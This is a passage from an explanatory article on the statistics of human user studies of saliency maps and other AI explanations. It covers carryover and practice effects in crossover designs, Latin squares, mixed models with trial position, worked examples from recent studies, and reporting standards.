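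With carryover, the differences are +12 and −7, and their mean is 2.5. Counterbalancing removes the practice effect but subtracts half of the carryover from the map effect. If the carryover were 8 points instead of 3, the maps would seem to have no effect. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes the same bias in crossover trials, in which patients receive two or more treatments one after another.

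The first block still gives the right answer, because participants have nothing to carry over yet. Those with maps score 64% and those without score 60%, a difference of 4 percentage points. But this comparison is much less precise, because it ignores half of the data and compares different people rather than comparing each person with themselves.

Li and colleagues warn that estimates are biased when researchers test for carryover and use only the first block if they find any. The test compares the total scores of people who started with maps and people who started without them. If those who started with maps happen to be more skilled, their total will be higher and the test may indicate carryover. The researchers will then use only the first block, where the same difference in skill makes the maps look better than they are.

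The test also misses most real carryover. Suppose scores in a block have a standard deviation of 10 points between people, and each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. A counterbalanced study then needs about 50 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point map effect, but more than 1,000 for the same chance of detecting 3 points of carryover. A non-significant test in a study of ordinary size therefore doesn't show that carryover is absent.

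Some statisticians therefore recommend crossover designs only where researchers have good reason to expect almost no carryover. Li and colleagues note that the design is inappropriate when an early treatment changes people permanently, as a vaccine does. A saliency map can have a similarly lasting effect if it teaches someone how a classifier works.

The results of a counterbalanced study are easy to misread even without carryover. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students, most with military training, supervise a simulated convoy twice. In one session, visual cues appeared whenever an eye tracker showed that the student had missed an important change. The cues directed attention, as saliency maps do, but were not saliency maps. Students performed better with the cues overall (p = .013), but the benefit was clear only for those who had started without them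 (p < .001). Those who had started with cues did about equally well in both sessions (p = .770). The researchers suggest that students used the cues more effectively once they knew the task.

Practice alone could produce this pattern. If cues and practice each add 5 points, students who start without cues improve by 10 points in the second session. Students who start with cues lose 5 points without them and gain 5 from practice, so their score stays the same. In a study with two conditions and two sessions, an interaction between condition and order is mathematically equivalent to a difference between the first and second session. The interaction that Jei and colleagues found (p = .035) therefore shows that students did better the second time, but not that cues help trained people more. The researchers recommend a follow-up study with separate groups.

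### Separate groups and a group that never sees maps

Between-participant designs avoid carryover between conditions but need many more people. Under the assumptions above, detecting the 4-point map effect would take about 200 people who each complete one block, compared with about 50 in a counterbalanced study. Recruiting the extra people is seldom a problem when any adult can take part. Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55% of the studies in their survey used between-participant designs, with an average of around 350 people without special expertise. Researchers can rarely recruit that many radiologists.

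People in separate groups still learn during the study, but what they learn from maps stays in the group that sees maps. To measure how much people learn, researchers can use four groups that differ in which blocks include maps. The table continues the bird example.

| First block | Second block | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | No maps | 60 | 68 |
| No maps | Maps | 60 | 72 |
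| Maps | No maps | 64 | 71 |
| Maps | Maps | 64 | 75 |

The group that never sees maps gains 8 points from practice. In the second block, people who see maps for the first time score 4 points more than this group, which is the map effect. People who have just lost their maps score 3 points more than the same group, which is the carryover.

If the effects simply add up, the group with maps in both blocks should score 75% in the second block. A score of 80% would suggest that people had become better at reading the maps.

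This design needs many participants because it compares different people with each other. With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting 3 points of carryover would take about 175 people in each group, or 700 in total. Researchers who can't recruit enough people for four groups can at least add the group that never sees maps, although this won't let them detect carryover.

### Latin squares for three or more conditions

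With more than two conditions, researchers often use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears once in each position. For three kinds of map, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB form a Latin square. With this design, participants have had the same average amount of practice before using each kind of map.

But in these three orders, A comes immediately before B twice and never immediately before C. If A teaches people something they use in the next block, B will look better than C for that reason alone. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call a design balanced for carryover if each condition comes immediately before every other condition equally often. For three conditions, this takes all six possible orders. They give the example of an asthma trial that divided 210 patients among the six orders. For four conditions,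 four well-chosen orders are enough, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB.

Balance does not remove carryover. The two orders in the bird example are balanced in this sense, and carryover still lowered the estimate from 4 to 2.5. With more conditions or blocks, balance makes it easier to estimate carryover separately in a statistical model. The carryover terms that Jiang and Chinchilli use cover only the treatment immediately before the current one. This is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body within weeks, but a participant who has worked out that snow means "wolf" may use the rule for the rest of the study.

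The number of orders grows quickly when researchers also want each image to appear in each condition. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) compared four ways of ordering the sentences of a written explanation. They combined a Latin square with rotations of the material, which gave 16 schedules for 122 participants, or seven to eight people per schedule. They acknowledge that these schedules did not balance every possible sequence of conditions.

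### Training, warm-up trials and breaks

Researchers can also try to complete most of the learning before they start measuring, for example by training people to a criterion, where everyone practises until they reach a set score. Jei and colleagues had students repeat a training mission until they finished with at least 25% of the convoy's health and had used all the important controls. The tutorial and training took 45 to 60 minutes, about as long as the two experimental sessions together. Students still seem to have improved between the sessions, so reaching the criterion didn't mean that they had finished learning.

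Participants can also reach a pass mark by luck. If they must get eight out of ten two-choice questions right and may try up to five times, someone who guesses every answer has about a one in four chance of passing. A stricter mark would exclude more guessers but also more slow learners, so the results would apply only to people who learn to read maps quickly.

Warm-up trials require fewer resources. Every participant first completes a fixed number of trials that the researchers leave out of the main analysis. In the earlier example, where people gained nothing from maps for ten trials, excluding those trials from a 40-trial study raises the average gain from 7.5 to 10 points. The 10-point gain describes people who already know how to read the maps, and the 7.5-point gain describes newcomers over their first 40 trials. Researchers should choose the number of warm-up trials in advance so that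 they can't pick the one that makes the maps look best. The group without maps needs the same number, or it will have had less practice.

A washout period leaves most learning intact and can lead some participants to drop out. In a within-participant design, someone who misses the second session provides no comparison between conditions, and those who return may be unusually motivated.

### Why each person needs a different image order

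Suppose everyone sees the same 40 photographs in the same order, without maps, and accuracy rises from 60% on the first 20 to 70% on the last 20. People may have gained 10 points from practice, or they may have learned nothing and the last 20 photographs were 10 points easier. They may also have gained 15 points from practice while the photographs became 5 points harder. In the score model, practice and image difficulty change together under this design, so the data determine only their sum. Adding participants would make the estimate of that sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

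A fixed order is less of a problem when researchers only want to compare a group with maps to a group without them. Both groups see the same photograph at the same point, so practice and difficulty cancel out. But the order can still make it look as if participants are learning to use the maps. If the last few photographs show small birds that are hard to find, the benefit of the maps will grow towards the end even if nobody has become better at reading them.

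The usual solution is to draw a new order for each participant, as Schuff and colleagues did with their 150 sentences. Each item then appears early for some people and late for others, so an analysis can estimate both the effect of practice and the difficulty of each item. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) asked 33 people to rank saliency maps from seven methods for 14 combinations of an artwork and a concept, such as "snake" or "convex mirror". The study randomized the order of the combinations for each person, and also the order of the seven maps within each combination.

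Random orders also help when people stop early, because they spread the missing responses more evenly across the items. Almost 38% of the participants in Schneider's study left some rankings incomplete. With a fixed order, most of the gaps would probably have fallen on the last artworks, which only the most persistent participants would have judged.

Randomising the image order for each participant adds some noise. One participant may see the hardest images first and another may see them last, which makes individual learning curves difficult to compare. In a small study, researchers can reduce this problem by dividing the images into sets of similar difficulty and randomising both the order of the sets and the order within each set.

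### Trial position in a mixed model

Once the image order varies between people, a mixed model can separate the terms in the score model. For answers that are either right or wrong, a suitable version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × map + b₂ × log(trial) + b₃ × map × log(trial) + person + image

The variable "map" is 1 if the participant sees a map and 0 otherwise, and "trial" is the trial position. The coefficient b₂ measures how accuracy changes with practice when there are no maps. The model uses the logarithm of trial position because people usually improve quickly at first and slowly later. On this scale, the step from trial 1 to trial 2 counts as much as the step from trial 20 to trial 40. The interaction coefficient b₃ measures how much faster people improve with maps. In a within-participant design, the model also needs a carryover term, such as the number of maps the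 person has already seen.

Many analyses include terms for person and image but leave out trial position. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses mixed models with random intercepts for participants and items to compare four kinds of AI support. The only other predictor in its first model of accuracy is the type of support, so that model can't show whether people learned.

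Leaving trial position out of an analysis matters most when the conditions are unevenly spread over the session. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Venturoso and colleagues, 2026), eight people repeatedly assembled and dismantled a pneumatic piston with full, partial or no on-screen guidance. A round took 238 seconds on average with full guidance and 178 seconds with none, but no clear difference remained (p = .97) when the researchers accounted for trial number, type of task and the number of steps the system recorded. In their model, the time per round fell by about 22% each time the number of rounds a person had done doubled.

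The same study also shows how easily a model with an interaction can be misread. In a model that assumed people learned at the same rate with every kind of guidance, scores for the smoothness of hand movements were 0.27 lower with partial than with full guidance. When the model allowed the rates to differ, the coefficient for partial guidance was only −0.135 and no longer significant (p = .16). With this interaction included, the coefficient describes the difference on the first trial alone, where log(trial) is zero, so the change does not mean that the benefit of full guidance had disappeared. To estimate the difference in the middle of the session, researchers can shift the scale so that zero falls there.

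Estimated scores rose fastest without guidance and slowest with partial guidance, but the interaction was not significant (p = .20), so Delphin and colleagues rightly avoid concluding that people learned at different rates. They also point out that everyone switched between the three kinds of guidance and carried over skills from one to another. Each curve therefore shows how well people did with one kind of guidance at a given point in the session, not what they learned from it. The curves are especially uncertain in the later rounds, because all eight people completed six rounds but only three completed ten and one completed twelve.

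A good model should also let the map effect vary from person to person. Otherwise, many answers from a few people who benefit a lot can look like strong evidence that everyone benefits. Delphin and colleagues tried to let the effect of guidance vary by participant, but eight people were too few to estimate that variation. The extremely small p-value for their main effect is therefore probably too low, although the effect kept its direction when they removed any one participant.

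Detecting a change in the effect of saliency maps takes more data than detecting the effect itself. If most of the noise comes from individual answers, a study needs about four times as many people to detect a 4-point growth in the maps' benefit between the first and second half of a session as it does to detect an average benefit of 4 points. When a study is only just large enough to detect the main effect, a non-significant interaction between maps and session half is weak evidence against learning.

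As people improve with practice, a map effect that stays constant in log-odds will shrink in percentage points. For example, if maps raise accuracy from 60% to 64%, the same change in log-odds raises it from 90% to only 91.4%. Researchers should plot the percentages next to the log-odds results so that readers don't mistake the smaller gain for a sign that people have stopped using the maps.

### A worked case: learning when to claim a pension

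An experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows why practice needs its own control group, although it used written explanations rather than saliency maps. In ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios, 189 participants chose the ages at which the people described should claim Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each scenario, participants saw the best ages and the size of their errors.

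During practice, 63 people saw no explanations. Another 63 saw actionable explanations, which gave reasons they could reuse, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The last 63 saw placebic explanations, which sounded helpful but added no information. Nobody saw explanations during the test. The table gives the average error in years.

| Explanations during practice | Practice | Test | Improvement |
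|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

People with actionable explanations improved by 0.43 years, but people with no explanations improved by 0.36. About five sixths of the improvement therefore also occurred without explanations, leaving a difference of 0.07 years, or less than a month. Shymanski and colleagues say the larger improvement emphasises the power of actionable explanations to promote understanding, but they report no test of whether the improvements differed between groups.

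The 0.36 years can't be attributed to practice alone either. For the test, the researchers removed a box of definitions and started paying bonuses for accurate answers, and the test scenarios may have been easier or harder than the practice ones. These changes affected all three groups, so they largely cancel out when one group's improvement is compared with another's.

Whether 0.07 years is a fair estimate depends on why the groups differed during practice, when people with actionable explanations already made errors 0.28 years smaller than people without explanations. In the test, the gap was 0.35 years (p = .073). If the people with actionable explanations happened to be better at the task, the explanations did not cause most of the gap in the test, and 0.07 years is a fair estimate.

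But participants saw an explanation after every practice scenario, so the explanations could help them from the second scenario onwards. The practice average may therefore include some of the benefit, and subtracting it would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The best estimate is the full 0.35 years if the groups were equally good at the start, and 0.21 years if half of the gap in practice came from differences in ability that persisted into the test.

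The first practice scenario could help decide between these possibilities, because everyone answered it before seeing any explanation. A gap between the groups on that scenario would suggest that they started out different. But a single scenario is a poor measure of ability, so it would be better to test people several times before the first explanation. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) did this with 66 people, who each solved two puzzles before the five in the main study. The analysis adjusted for individual skill using their performance on the first two.

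*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured participants before and after they worked with an AI and compared the change across three conditions. Its statistical model also assumes that random assignment makes the groups nearly equal at the start, so chance differences in the first measurement affect the result less.

The choice of measure also affected the conclusion of the pension study. In the test, people with actionable explanations did not make significantly smaller errors than people without explanations, but they earned significantly higher bonuses (p = .036). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it rewarded near misses but did not distinguish between large errors. Because both measures come from the same answers and only one shows a significant difference, the evidence for a benefit over no explanations is modest.

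### When maps change how fast people learn

All the corrections so far assume that saliency maps have a single, fixed effect. If maps make people learn faster, their effect depends on the length of the study, and no ordering of conditions can remove that dependence.

Suppose everyone starts at 60% and can reach at most 80%. Without maps, people improve by half a percentage point per trial and reach 80% after 40 trials. With maps, they improve by a full percentage point per trial and get there after 20. The table gives the approximate benefit that studies of different lengths would find.

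| Trials per person | Average benefit of maps | Benefit on the last trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 20 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 5 points | 0 points |
| 80 | 2.5 points | 0 points |

A researcher who tests people after 20 trials will report a large benefit, while one who tests them after 40 will report none, and both results will be correct. Colin and colleagues' experiment with leaves, in which the group without maps gradually caught up, may be a real example of this.

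Counterbalancing makes the problem worse in this case. Suppose maps double the speed of learning, and each person does 20 trials with maps and 20 without, keeping everything they have learned. People who start without maps average 65% in the first block and 77.5% in the second, a difference of 12.5 percentage points in favour of maps. People who start with maps average 70% and then 80%, a difference of 10 points against maps. The mean of the two differences is only 1.25 points in favour of maps.

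Researchers should report the learning curve for each condition. They can also report how many trials people need to reach a given accuracy. For example, people might need 20 trials to reach 80% accuracy with saliency maps and 40 without them. Saving 20 trials is valuable to someone who will use a classifier for an afternoon, but hardly matters to a doctor who will use it for years.

A learning curve recorded while maps are on the screen also doesn't show how much people will retain. Delphin and colleagues cite the guidance hypothesis from motor-skill research, which holds that frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but may limit what people remember or can apply elsewhere. Researchers need a later test without maps to find out whether saliency maps have this effect.

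### What a paper should report

The guidelines by Rong and colleagues are a good starting point. They recommend including a no-explanation condition, because when explanations are compared only with each other, one will score best even if none of them helps. Researchers should register their measures, hypotheses, exclusion rules and sample size before collecting data. Afterwards, they should report the exact conditions and statistical tests, and the number of people in each condition.

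These guidelines treat learning mainly as something to prevent in within-participant studies by using random orders or a Latin square. They also note that researchers have not yet properly investigated how seeing explanations repeatedly differs from seeing one once. Even studies designed to prevent learning effects should report how large those effects were.

Medicine has more detailed rules. Jiang and Chinchilli recommend the crossover-trial extension of CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting standards for randomised trials. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) provides another extension for trials in which whole groups switch between treatments. This extension would suit a study where hospitals use an AI with saliency maps for some months and without them for others.

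Two further standards apply to medical AI. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, CONSORT-AI covers how people interact with the AI, what skills they need and how researchers analyse errors. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the DECIDE-AI checklist for early clinical studies, under which researchers should describe the intended users. For saliency maps, the necessary skills include reading the maps, so a paper should state how much practice its participants had at this.

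Reporting standards are necessary because even experienced researchers often leave out information readers need. Li and colleagues examined reports of 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments. Only 18% mentioned testing whether results differed between periods, and 10% mentioned testing for carryover. 72% presented the results as if different patients had received each treatment, and only 19% gave separate results for the first period.

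In the bird example with carryover, the average score is 68% with maps and 65.5% without them, and a reader who sees only these figures will conclude that maps add 2.5 points. Participants who start without maps average 60% in the first block and 72% in the second, while those who start with maps average 64% and then 71%. These four averages also show the 4-point difference in the first block and the large improvement between blocks.

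A user study of saliency maps should therefore report at least the following:

- the orders of conditions and images, how many people had each order, and whether each person had a new random one
- what people did before the first scored trial, including the number of practice trials, whether these had maps, any pass mark and how many people failed it
- when participants saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and the map
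- average scores for each block in each order, as well as for each condition
- accuracy by trial position for each condition, with the uncertainty and the number of people at each point
- the full statistical model, with the estimated interaction between maps and trial position and its confidence interval, even if it is not significant

Researchers should also publish each participant's answers with the trial position, the image, the condition and the AI's output. Others could then fit a different learning curve, look for participants who suddenly discovered a rule, or combine several small studies to estimate an interaction that they couldn't detect from any one study alone.
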